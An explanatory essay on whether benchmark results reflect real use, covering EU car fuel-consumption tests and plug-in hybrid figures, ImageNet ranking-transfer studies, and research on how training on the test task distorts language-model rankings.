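Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a laboratory must measure the car's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Buyers compare cars by the results, many governments base taxes on them, and under rules adopted in 2009 the EU fines makers whose new cars emit too much CO2 on average. SPEC replaces its suite of processor benchmarks every few years, but the EU kept almost the same car test from the 1990s until 2017. Over the last 16 of those years, official fuel consumption fell about three times as much as consumption on the road.

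### The old cycle and its allowances

The old test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A driver in a laboratory put the car on rollers, which resisted the wheels roughly as the air and the road would, and followed a fixed speed profile for just under 20 minutes and 11 kilometres. The car went through a slow city pattern four times, never exceeding 50 kilometres an hour, and then a faster stretch that briefly reached 120. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 from a standstill, and it stood still for almost a quarter of the test.

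The laboratory measured the CO2 in the exhaust and calculated fuel consumption from it. Either figure can be closely estimated from the other. For example, a petrol car that burns 5 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 114 grams of CO2 per kilometre.

Every maker's cars followed the same speed profile, but the run rules left testers a lot of room:

- Makers set the resistance of the rollers from a coasting test, in which they let the car slow down on a track and timed it. They could choose a smooth track and tyres that rolled easily.
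- They could test a version of the car without heavy optional equipment.
- They could start with a fully charged battery, so the engine had less charging to do.
- The air conditioning stayed off, and the laboratory could be as warm as 30 °C, which thins the engine oil.
- They could declare a CO2 figure up to 4 percent below the one the laboratory measured.

If five small allowances in a test each lower the measured fuel consumption by 4 percent, the official figure is 0.96⁵, or 82 percent, of what it would otherwise be, and the car uses 23 percent more fuel than its label suggests. Fortune's *Europe's carmakers are cheating more and more on their fuel claims* (2016) calls this cheating, which is a strong word because the same article explains that the rules allowed idealised conditions.

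Carmakers also designed cars that did well on the test cycle. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel on the cycle, where the car is stationary for a quarter of the time, than on a motorway. As with compiler tuning for SPEC's programs, the saving was real, but many drivers saved less fuel this way than the test showed.

### How researchers measured the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that helped expose Volkswagen's diesel fraud, began comparing cars' official fuel consumption with their consumption on the road in 2012. It started with data on 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record how far they drive and how much fuel they buy. The sixth edition of its series, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), used data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources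 in eight countries. These sources included fuel cards, leasing companies and car magazines.

For each car on Spritmonitor, they divided all the fuel it had used by the distance it had driven, leaving out cars with less than 1,500 kilometres on record. They then looked up the official figure for the same model and engine, and calculated how far real consumption exceeded it as a percentage of the official figure. A car that officially uses 5 litres per 100 kilometres and really uses 6 has an excess of 20 percent, or a ratio of real to official consumption of 1.2.

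One driver's figure is of little use because aggressive driving or a hilly commute can change it a lot, but averages over several thousand drivers are much steadier. People who log every tank of fuel may drive more economically than others, but Tietge and colleagues assume that any such bias is constant and so doesn't affect the trend. This assumption is plausible because the excess rose in every sample, including those from fuel cards and leasing companies, whose drivers hadn't signed up to a fuel-saving website.

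The editions give slightly different figures:

- Mock, Tietge and colleagues (2014), in *From Laboratory to Road*, found an average excess that grew from 8 percent for cars of 2001 to 38 percent for cars of 2013.
- The 2017 edition put it at 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2016, according to Wheels Within Wales' *mileage gap widens between test and true figures*.
- The 2019 edition gave 8 percent for 2001 and 39 percent for 2017, and found almost no change between 2016 and 2017. It must therefore have revised the earlier 42 percent downwards.

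Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, used only Spritmonitor data for the older cars and found an excess of 4 percent in 2001, which peaked at about 37 percent in 2016. The levels differ between studies, partly because company cars have a larger excess than private ones, but the last three of these comparisons all show a rise of 31 to 33 percentage points. A research review outside the ICCT's series, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, also reported a difference of 30 to 40 percent that kept growing. "From roughly 9 to roughly 40 percent" is a fair summary.

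The ICCT's 2014 report found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption jumped when makers redesigned a model. This suggests that much of the growth in the gap came from the cars and the way makers tested them. Worse traffic or more use of air conditioning could also have widened the gap, but would have done so gradually, for old and new designs alike.

The timing also fits Goodhart's law. Official CO2 emissions fell by about 1 percent a year before the EU set binding limits and by about 3 percent a year afterward. The gap between official and real-world figures began to grow faster after 2007, shortly before the EU adopted the limits, but carmakers expected them and some countries already taxed cars by their official emissions.

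### Why a 30 percent fall was only 10 percent

Suppose a car officially uses 10 litres per 100 kilometres and its successor uses 7, while the excess grows from 9 to 40 percent:

| | Old car | New car | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official consumption | 10.0 | 7.0 | −30% |
| Real consumption ÷ official | 1.09 | 1.40 | +28% |
| Real consumption | 10.9 | 9.8 | −10% |

The official figure had to fall by 22 percent just to keep real fuel consumption from rising, so only the reduction beyond 22 percent saved fuel.

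Europe's actual figures are almost the same as those in the example. Average official emissions of new cars fell 30 percent, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Tietge and colleagues found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by 8 percent at the start of this period and 39 percent at the end, so real emissions fell only 10 percent, from about 184 grams to about 165. An average driver paid about 400 euros a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

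The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption changed over time across the whole industry, so a chart of official figures showed the wrong trend even though every car had followed the same speed profile. Rankings also became less reliable. Among cars on Spritmonitor, the excess over the official figure varied more in 2017 than in 2001, so a lower official figure was weaker evidence that a car would use less fuel.

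### The WLTP and the changeover

The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) applied to new models from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. Like the previous test, it is run on rollers, but it lasts 30 minutes instead of 20 and covers 23 kilometres. The top speed is 131 kilometres an hour, and the car accelerates harder and is stationary for only about an eighth of the time. According to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, the speed profile is based on a worldwide survey of how people drive.

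The rules for running the test changed as much as the driving cycle did. Optional equipment now counts towards a car's official figure, the laboratory corrects for any charge taken from the battery, and in Europe it adjusts the result to 14 °C, close to the average outdoor temperature. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT expected the new test to halve the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption, but also warned of new loopholes.

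Díaz and colleagues found that cars registered in 2018 used on average 30 percent more fuel than their NEDC figures but only about 8 percent more than their WLTP figures. The gap with WLTP then grew to about 12 percent for cars registered in 2023 and seems to have levelled off in 2024.

Official figures from before and after the change of test were not directly comparable. The EU's limits were still in NEDC terms until 2020, so each new car needed both a WLTP and an NEDC value. Makers usually tested the car on the WLTP, and software from the European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated its NEDC value. Because many cars had both values, the old and new series could be linked, as with SPEC's suites.

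The EU used the ratio between the two values to convert its limits to the new test. A higher ratio meant more lenient limits later, so carmakers had a reason to keep the old figure low and the new one high.

To compare cars of 2009 and 2022, the ICCT divided WLTP values by 1.21 in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024). After this conversion, official emissions of cars with combustion engines fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, or 19.5 percent. Without it, the 2022 figure would be about 143 grams, only 2 percent below the 2009 figure. A conversion factor of 1.15 would give a fall of 15 percent, and a factor of 1.27 would give 23 percent.

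Real consumption can be compared without such a factor, because it doesn't depend on which official test is in use. In Spritmonitor's records, real emissions fell 5.8 percent over the same years, from 172 to 162 grams. Data from actual use can therefore link the results of two versions of a benchmark, and also show how far each version's results are from real use.

### What the fuel meters recorded

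New cars registered in the EU since 2021 must have a meter that records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance driven. Garages read the meter during repairs and servicing, and since 2023 inspectors have read it too if the owner agrees. Some cars send the data to their makers wirelessly. The European Environment Agency matches the readings with each car's laboratory result. Its latest dataset covers about 9 million cars and 0.9 million vans registered between 2021 and 2024.

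The Commission's first analysis, of cars registered in 2021, found an excess of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel cars, while plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, according to WhichCar's *PHEVs emit 350% more CO2 than claimed*. Díaz and colleagues later had readings for many more of the 2021 cars and weighted them by the number of each version sold, which gave a lower figure for petrol. Their average excess over the WLTP figures was:

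| Type of car | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Petrol plug-in hybrid | 257% | 318% | 387% |
| Diesel plug-in hybrid | 370% | 427% | 736% |

The petrol and diesel rows include non-plug-in hybrids. The excess over official figures in these rows is several percentage points higher than in Spritmonitor's data, probably because Spritmonitor's users mostly drive private cars, while companies register about 60 percent of new cars in Europe.

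Meters also make it possible to compare makers. Between 2021 and 2023, Toyota's petrol and diesel cars used on average 9 percent more fuel than their official figures, and Renault's used 26 percent more. At these averages, a Renault with an official figure of 5.0 litres would use 6.3, and a Toyota with an official figure of 5.5 would use 6.0. A buyer who relied on the official figures to save fuel would choose the Renault, even though it uses more. Some of the difference between makers may come from their customers, since the fuel use that meters record depends on driving habits as well as the car's efficiency.

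### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed electric share

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the grid or on a combustion engine. The laboratory tests it both ways, but the official figure also depends on how much people drive on electricity, which no laboratory can measure. Regulators therefore assume a share, called the utility factor:

official CO2 = share × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − share) × CO2 in engine mode

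According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the official method assumed that plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 drove 84 percent of their distance on electricity, but the meters showed 27 percent. Oeko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) also put the electric share at about a quarter. A car that emits nothing in battery mode and 150 grams per kilometre in engine mode would average 24 grams per kilometre at the assumed share and 110 at the measured one, more than four times as much.

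Transport & Environment's *How to fix the plug-in hybrid loophole* explains that regulators had no data on how people used plug-in hybrids, so they based their original assumption on how people used conventional cars. Data from conventional cars can show how many trips would fit within a battery's range, but not whether the owner of a plug-in hybrid will charge it.

Correcting the share of electric driving wouldn't close the whole gap between official and real-world emissions. A plug-in hybrid's engine often cuts in during electric driving because the electric motor is too weak on its own, and Transport & Environment put average emissions in that mode at 68 grams per kilometre.

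The newest figures, for cars registered in 2024, come from Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids show real emissions of 145 grams per kilometre, compared with 24 in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams. A year earlier, the plug-in hybrid figures were 138 grams in real use and 28 in the official test.

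The excess rose from 386 to 500 percent in that year, mostly because the official figure fell. The difference between real and official emissions grew by only a tenth, from 110 to 121 grams. When an official figure is close to zero, grams are a better measure of the gap than percentages. Still, the official figures showed emissions falling by 15 percent when real emissions rose by 5 percent.

Plug-in hybrids are a major reason Europe's official averages remain misleading under the WLTP. Average official emissions of all new cars fell 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, from 147 to 106 grams, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell 15 percent. Excluding battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, official emissions fell 16 percent and real emissions fell 1 percent.

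The EU has begun to correct the assumed share of electric driving. Autocar's *UK PHEVs set to avoid Europe-wide CO2 rises* describes a new rule that lowers it. The rule applied to newly launched models from January 2025, and makers had until the end of that year to retest the rest of their ranges. Peter Mock, who directs the ICCT in Europe, says in newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) that the official figures are still inaccurate after this correction.

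The EU had scheduled a further correction for 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that member states and the European Parliament can still object. According to *Good on Paper* by the blogger LeRaffl (2026), a committee of national experts is due to vote on 8 December.

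The Commission argues that the delay gives makers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourages longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay, mainly for the sake of suppliers. A longer range helps an owner who charges every night. But the formula also assigns a higher assumed electric share to cars with a longer range, so the delay protects the cars whose official figures depend most on that assumption. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had expected the average excess to fall from about 300 to about 200 percent in 2027, based partly on fuel-card data (TNO, 2025), but that now looks doubtful.

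Changing the share reduces comparability less than changing the driving cycle did, because the laboratory measurements in battery mode and engine mode stay the same. Anyone who has those measurements can recalculate an older car's official figure with the new share, without a conversion factor.

### Why regulators still test in laboratories

A laboratory test is repeatable, because the same laboratory gets the same result twice, and reproducible, because another laboratory gets it too. Road tests are much less repeatable and reproducible because wind, traffic and temperature vary. Consistency matters a great deal in an official test. The EU fines a maker 95 euros for each gram over its limit, multiplied by the number of cars it registers that year. An error of one gram, less than 1 percent of the average car's emissions, could cost a maker that registers a million cars 95 million euros.

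A standard test is also fairer to makers than road data. If regulators used road data, a company whose customers drive fast on German motorways would do worse than one that sells the same car to more careful drivers. A standard test also lets makers plan a car years ahead and challenge a result by repeating the test, which they couldn't do if the figure depended on how next year's customers drove.

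These are good reasons to measure an engine on rollers, but they don't justify an assumed electric share of 84 percent. That figure is perfectly repeatable only because it didn't come from measuring plug-in hybrids. These reasons also didn't require the NEDC's generous allowances, since a test with stricter rules about tyres or battery charge is just as easy to repeat.

Standards for household appliances involve the same tradeoff. Researchers compared European test standards for washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners with how people use these appliances at home. They found that repeatability, reproducibility and cost took priority over how closely the tests matched real use. The washing machine test, for example, uses artificially stained cloth strips and a detergent of fixed composition, because real dirt varies and commercial detergents keep changing.

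A test can approximate real use without copying it, as the refrigerator test does. People open a refrigerator about 20 times a day and put warm food inside, but laboratories test it empty with the door shut. They make up for this by keeping the room warmer, a condition any laboratory can reproduce. The measured total energy use may be about right, but the test can't distinguish a refrigerator that loses a lot of cold air when opened from one that loses little, so it may rank models incorrectly.

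The rules around the refrigerator test also gave manufacturers a reason to describe their models as suitable for tropical climates. The rules treated such a refrigerator as 20 percent larger than it was, which made its energy use look better for its size. Manufacturers claimed that nearly three quarters of models worked above 38 °C, a temperature few European kitchens reach.

### Measuring the gap every year

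On-board meters let regulators keep the laboratory test and still measure how far its results differ from real use. Every car has an official result from the same procedure, and millions also have a record of their fuel use on the road. According to the European Environment Agency, the Commission tracks the gap over time to judge whether the WLTP remains representative. With the NEDC, researchers had to estimate the gap using data from websites and fuel cards, and it had been growing for about a decade before the ICCT published its first estimate.

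The Commission also has to assess whether it could use the meters to adjust makers' CO2 results from 2030. The ICCT has proposed lowering a maker's limits in proportion to the growth of the gap between its real and official emissions, so a maker could gain nothing by improving its cars only in the laboratory. If real emissions were 18 percent above official ones in the base year and 24 percent above them later, a limit of 100 grams would become 100 × 1.18 ÷ 1.24, or about 95 grams.

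Such a rule would also address most of the fairness objection, because it compares each maker with its own past. A maker whose customers have always driven fast would be no worse off than any other. The rule would still be unfair to a maker whose customers changed, for example because it started selling more cars to company fleets.

Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association ACEA called the ICCT's road data "not fully representative" and argued that the official meters had not been running long enough to show a trend. The second objection was reasonable when the meters had produced only a year or two of data, but they now cover four years of new cars, and the growth for plug-in hybrids is far too large to be explained by sampling. The rise of one or two points for petrol and diesel cars is less certain, because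 the readings cover about 41 percent of such cars registered in 2021 but only 13 percent of those from 2023, and the newest data may contain too many expensive models that transmit wirelessly.

Errors in the meters could become a problem if fines depend on the readings. EU rules allow an error of up to 5 percent, which is several times the growth of the petrol gap between 2021 and 2023. A maker whose meters read slightly low, but within the tolerance, would appear to have closed part of its gap. Independent checks against fuel bought at the pump would help, and TNO has found that Dutch fuel-card data agree well with the meters.

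Coverage should improve soon, because the Euro 7 standard, which took effect on 29 November 2026, requires newly approved models to send their readings wirelessly. But battery-electric cars are exempt in its first stage. TNO found that electric cars on Dutch roads are using more energy per kilometre over time, largely because they are getting heavier, even though their official consumption is falling slightly.

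## ImageNet: do rankings carry over to other images?

On-board fuel meters let European regulators compare a car's official test result with its consumption on the road. Image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph shows, have no such meter, so researchers have checked ImageNet, the main test of these programs for about a decade, by running the same models on other images and seeing whether the same ones scored highest. The yearly ImageNet contest ended in 2017, and the models in these studies date mostly from 2012 to 2022, but the results are still some of the best evidence on whether a ranking holds when the test images change.

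### The contest

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Systems had to sort each photograph into one of 1,000 categories. The organisers collected the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. They added 90 categories for breeds of dog to make the task harder. All entrants could train their systems on the same labelled photographs, roughly 1,000 per category.

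About 20 percent of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, according to an estimate cited in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A photograph of a desk, for example, may also show a lamp and a keyboard. The contest therefore counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a system's five best guesses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that this is a poor definition of success and that a metric accepting every correct label would be better. The choice of metric changes the scores but has little effect on the models' ranking.

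With five guesses per image, the best entry's error rate was 11 percent in 2013 and 7 percent in 2014, and the best model of 2018 had 4 percent. With one guess, the error rate fell from 43.5 percent for AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to 17.1 percent for the best model of 2018.

Few benchmarks have tracked progress for as long as ImageNet. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks and used it as their example of steady growth. A large fraction of the others quickly approached saturation.

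This long use was also a reason to doubt the rankings. Most researchers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 public photographs, whereas the referees in DARPA's mature speech evaluations kept the test data hidden. If hundreds of teams try many variations and keep whichever scores best, some of the gains will be luck with those particular photographs, and after enough years the ranking might reflect little besides that luck.

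### A second test set made the same way

To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals.
2. They showed online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image.
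3. They mixed some of the original test photographs into the grids, which told them how often workers accepted the old images.
4. For each category, they chose ten new photographs with a similar spread of acceptance rates, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

They then ran more than 65 models on the resulting 10,000 photographs. These are the single-guess results for eight of them:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
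|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best one fell from 96 to 90 percent, about what the 2013 winner scored on the old photographs, so the drop was as large as five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, though. PNASNet fell two places, but its accuracy on the new images has a margin of error of about one point either way, which is enough to change the order of the top models.

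A company that expected 83 percent accuracy from the best model would have been badly misled, even on photographs from the same website, but it could still have relied on the rankings to choose the better model.

The results also count against the fear about reusing the test. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the older networks did. They had been tuned the most, so they should have lost the most if their lead had come from fitting the old photographs. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to all the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had raised all the scores by a similar amount, but that would not change the ranking.

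The trend is less certain than the ranking because it depends on the measure. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new, so progress looks slightly greater on the new test. But the error rate fell by 61 percent on the old photographs and only 50 percent on the new.

### Why the level moved and the order didn't

Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to the choice of photographs. From the same pool of candidates, they made another test set from the ten images in each category that workers had accepted most often. Average accuracy on this set was 2 points higher than on the original test set. It was 3 points lower on a set of images that at least 70 percent of workers had accepted, and 12 points lower on the main new set. All three sets had correct labels. The 14-point spread is about as large as the range of accuracy among the convolutional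 networks (the dominant type of image classifier at the time) that came after AlexNet.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, explain why ImageNet's photographs may be unusually easy to classify. People who choose pictures by looking at them tend to pick stereotypical ones. When Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching image captions alone, the pictures varied more, and models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

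A simple mathematical model, also from Recht and colleagues, shows how harder photographs can lower every score without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill s and each photograph a difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose σ² is 3 and two classifiers have skills of 1 and 2. On a test with an average difficulty of 0, they score Φ(0.5) = 69 percent and Φ(1) = 84 percent. If the average difficulty rises to 0.6, they score 58 and 76 percent. The more skilled classifier scores higher for any values of μ and σ, so the order can't change.

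The formula assumes that one number can describe a classifier's skill and another a photograph's difficulty. The classifiers' ranking could change if some images were hard for one classifier but easy for another, and that is more likely with a different kind of image. A new set of Flickr photographs in the same 1,000 categories barely tests this possibility, because it contains the same kind of image.

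### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether rankings carry over to a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. It has 1,000 categories, none of which appear in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. A language model selected them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the categories, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets differ so much that a classifier learned to tell which one an image came from with 97 percent accuracy.

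Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to the more recent Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The researchers had fixed in advance how much tuning each design would get, to avoid steering the results towards the order they already knew.

Accuracy on the other dataset was much lower, about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet. But the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the other designs' relative improvements over AlexNet matched almost as closely.

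The trend in error rates again differs between the datasets. Errors fell from 43 to 15 percent on ImageNet, nearly threefold, but only from 60 to 40 percent on ImageNot. Wrong labels could explain this. If 30 percent of ImageNot's labels were wrong, even a perfect classifier would score only about 70 percent, and avoidable errors would have fallen from 30 to 10 percent, also threefold. The 30 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how a test with many wrong labels can preserve a ranking while hiding much of the improvement.

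The identical order is strong evidence that rankings carry over, since nine designs can be ranked in 362,880 ways. The evidence is weaker than it would be if all those orders were equally likely, because several of the designs are years apart and differ greatly in accuracy. It is easy to rank AlexNet and ConvNeXt correctly, for example. Some neighbours in the ranking, such as EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt at the top, have nearly equal ImageNet scores, and retraining them might well swap their order.

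### Camera traps, skin lesions and cassava leaves

ImageNot's pictures, like ImageNet's, come from the web. Many users of image recognition work with pictures that nobody would post there. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 models already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on six practical datasets, and tuned each one extensively. For models with more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, they calculated how much a better ImageNet score helped:

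| Dataset | What the model has to recognise | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 1.1 points |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.5 points |
| Cassava | Leaf diseases | 0.2 points |
| APTOS | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 0.0 points |

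On four of the six datasets, models that did better on ImageNet showed almost no gain. The gains on the other two were larger but are uncertain, because the results scatter widely and the calculation covers fewer than 19 models.

For the satellite images, the reason is that every model with more than 60 percent on ImageNet already got at least 98.5 percent of them right, which left almost no room for improvement. There was more room on the cassava leaves. In a public competition on that dataset, the winner reported 89.4 percent for a MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, and 88.8 percent for a Vision Transformer, although Vision Transformers do much better on ImageNet. The winner reached 91.3 percent by combining several models.

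Results on the eye-disease images also had room to improve. Varying the colours and angles of the training pictures improved them more than switching to a newer network did, so a clinic that only adopted the latest ImageNet leader would have missed the larger gain.

Only 8.8 percent of the skin images show a melanoma, so a program that called every image harmless would be 91.2 percent accurate but useless. Fang and colleagues therefore used a metric based on how reliably a model rates malignant images as more suspicious than harmless ones. ImageNet scores predicted this metric less well than they predicted plain accuracy on the same dataset.

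*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) tested 500 randomly generated network designs, including many that nobody would have published. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects, but they tended to do worse than other designs on pictures of power lines.

### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the difference comes from which models the studies compare. Fang and colleagues also saw clear upward trends across all 19 models, and saw them fade only after leaving out the weakest models, such as AlexNet. The large early advances may have helped on nearly all kinds of images, while later refinements may have helped mainly on ImageNet and similar pictures.

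There are signs of this even within ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against a corrected set of labels. Among the weaker half of the models, gains on the original labels closely tracked gains on the corrected ones, but the relationship weakened among the best models. Several models already agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did, so further gains on the original labels could partly come from matching their mistakes more closely.

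The range of models can't be the whole explanation, because ImageNot preserved the order among the strongest designs too. Fang and colleagues suspect the source of the images. An earlier study by Kornblith found that ImageNet scores predicted results well on 12 other datasets, all from the web. Fang and colleagues reproduced that finding on one of those datasets with their own procedure, so the procedure probably didn't cause the flat results. The number of categories and training images didn't explain the difference either.

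But similarity to ImageNet's pictures is a poor guide to which datasets show gains. The protein dataset showed the largest gain even though ImageNet contains few microscope images, while the cassava dataset showed almost no gain even though ImageNet contains some plants. A model's performance on the other practical datasets was a better guide. On five of the six datasets, its average score on the others helped predict its result even after accounting for its ImageNet score. Practical tasks therefore seem to share part of a ranking that ImageNet scores don't capture.

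The studies also answer different questions. Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether researchers would have picked the same winning designs if they had competed on another large web dataset, and it appears they would have. A hospital with a few thousand scans needs to test the newest design on its own images to learn whether it will help with them.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who co-wrote the ImageNot study, accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks: they narrow research, encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. He argues that public test sets should never have worked by the standards of statistics, yet deep learning advanced through them for a decade. He thinks this was possible because researchers needed the tests only to tell better models from worse ones. He therefore calls rankings, rather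 than accuracy figures, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

On this view, a benchmark can have wrong labels and unrealistic pictures and still be useful, as long as its flaws affect all models about equally.

The argument works well for researchers, who want to know which idea to build on, but less well for users. A clinic that screens for eye disease has to know how many cases the program will miss, and even the best of ten programs may miss too many. Hardt also overgeneralizes when he writes that a model that is better on ImageNet is better elsewhere too. The cassava and power-line results contradict this.

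Hardt is more cautious about language models. Researchers in the ImageNet contest trained their models on the same photographs, but developers of language models each choose their own training text. He compares two such models to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much training on the test task matters. This means training a model on questions similar to those in the test, whereas contamination means training it on the test questions themselves. Training on the test task is legitimate. For example, some developers add question-and-answer examples to the training text, and others choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores.

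The study covers 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It uses two tests that were prominent from 2022 to 2024: MMLU, with multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, with mathematical problems that take several steps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and fitted this equation:

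A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and r is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold c, models score no better than r. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

The newer models' lead over the older ones became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before the test. Without that training, the lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and it looked as if developers had learned to get much more out of the same computing power. The extra training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical examples for GSM8K. It improved the older models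 a great deal and the newer ones only a little.

Two further experiments support preparation as the cause. In one, researchers gave the extra training only to a copy of each older model, and the trained copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models. In the other, they changed the form of the questions. Two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead in that format. They had a large lead when the same questions listed four answers to choose from. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers converted it from multiple choice to the continuation format. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern much better than memorised answers would.

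Giving the models equal preparation also changed their ranking. The 56 models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. These changes are far larger than those Recht and colleagues saw with new photographs. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured as accuracy for a given amount of computation, shrank to a sixth of its original size.

The newer models may still have been better to use. Someone who wants help with mathematics benefits from a model trained on mathematics, even if that training accounts for its score. Newer models also tend to be smaller for the same training computation, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion. The adjustment matters more to someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job, because that training may erase another model's initial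 advantage.

### Equal preparation on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 versions. They then compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the training. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order rose from 76 to 88 percent. For comparison, the supercomputer benchmarks HPL and HPCG rank 84 percent of pairs among ten leading machines in the same order.

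The extra training seems to reveal a difference that already existed between the models, rather than simply making them more alike. Before any extra training, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after the models' release. For models not trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed closely with the later benchmark rankings (0.78).

But size probably explains much of the agreement. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models tend to score higher on any benchmark when all are equally prepared. A buyer usually chooses between models that are much closer in size.

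*Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome in a mathematical model, because at least one developer could always gain by preparing differently. It also shows that if every AI model gets the same tuning before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the AI models by their underlying quality.

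The models most people use are hard to prepare equally for a test. Doing so costs more than running an ordinary test, and many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. Some commercial developers also don't make it easy for outsiders to train their models further. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for this and hope that tests with equal preparation will give them a reason to change. Until they do, a ranking of commercial models will partly reflect how well each developer prepared its model for the test.

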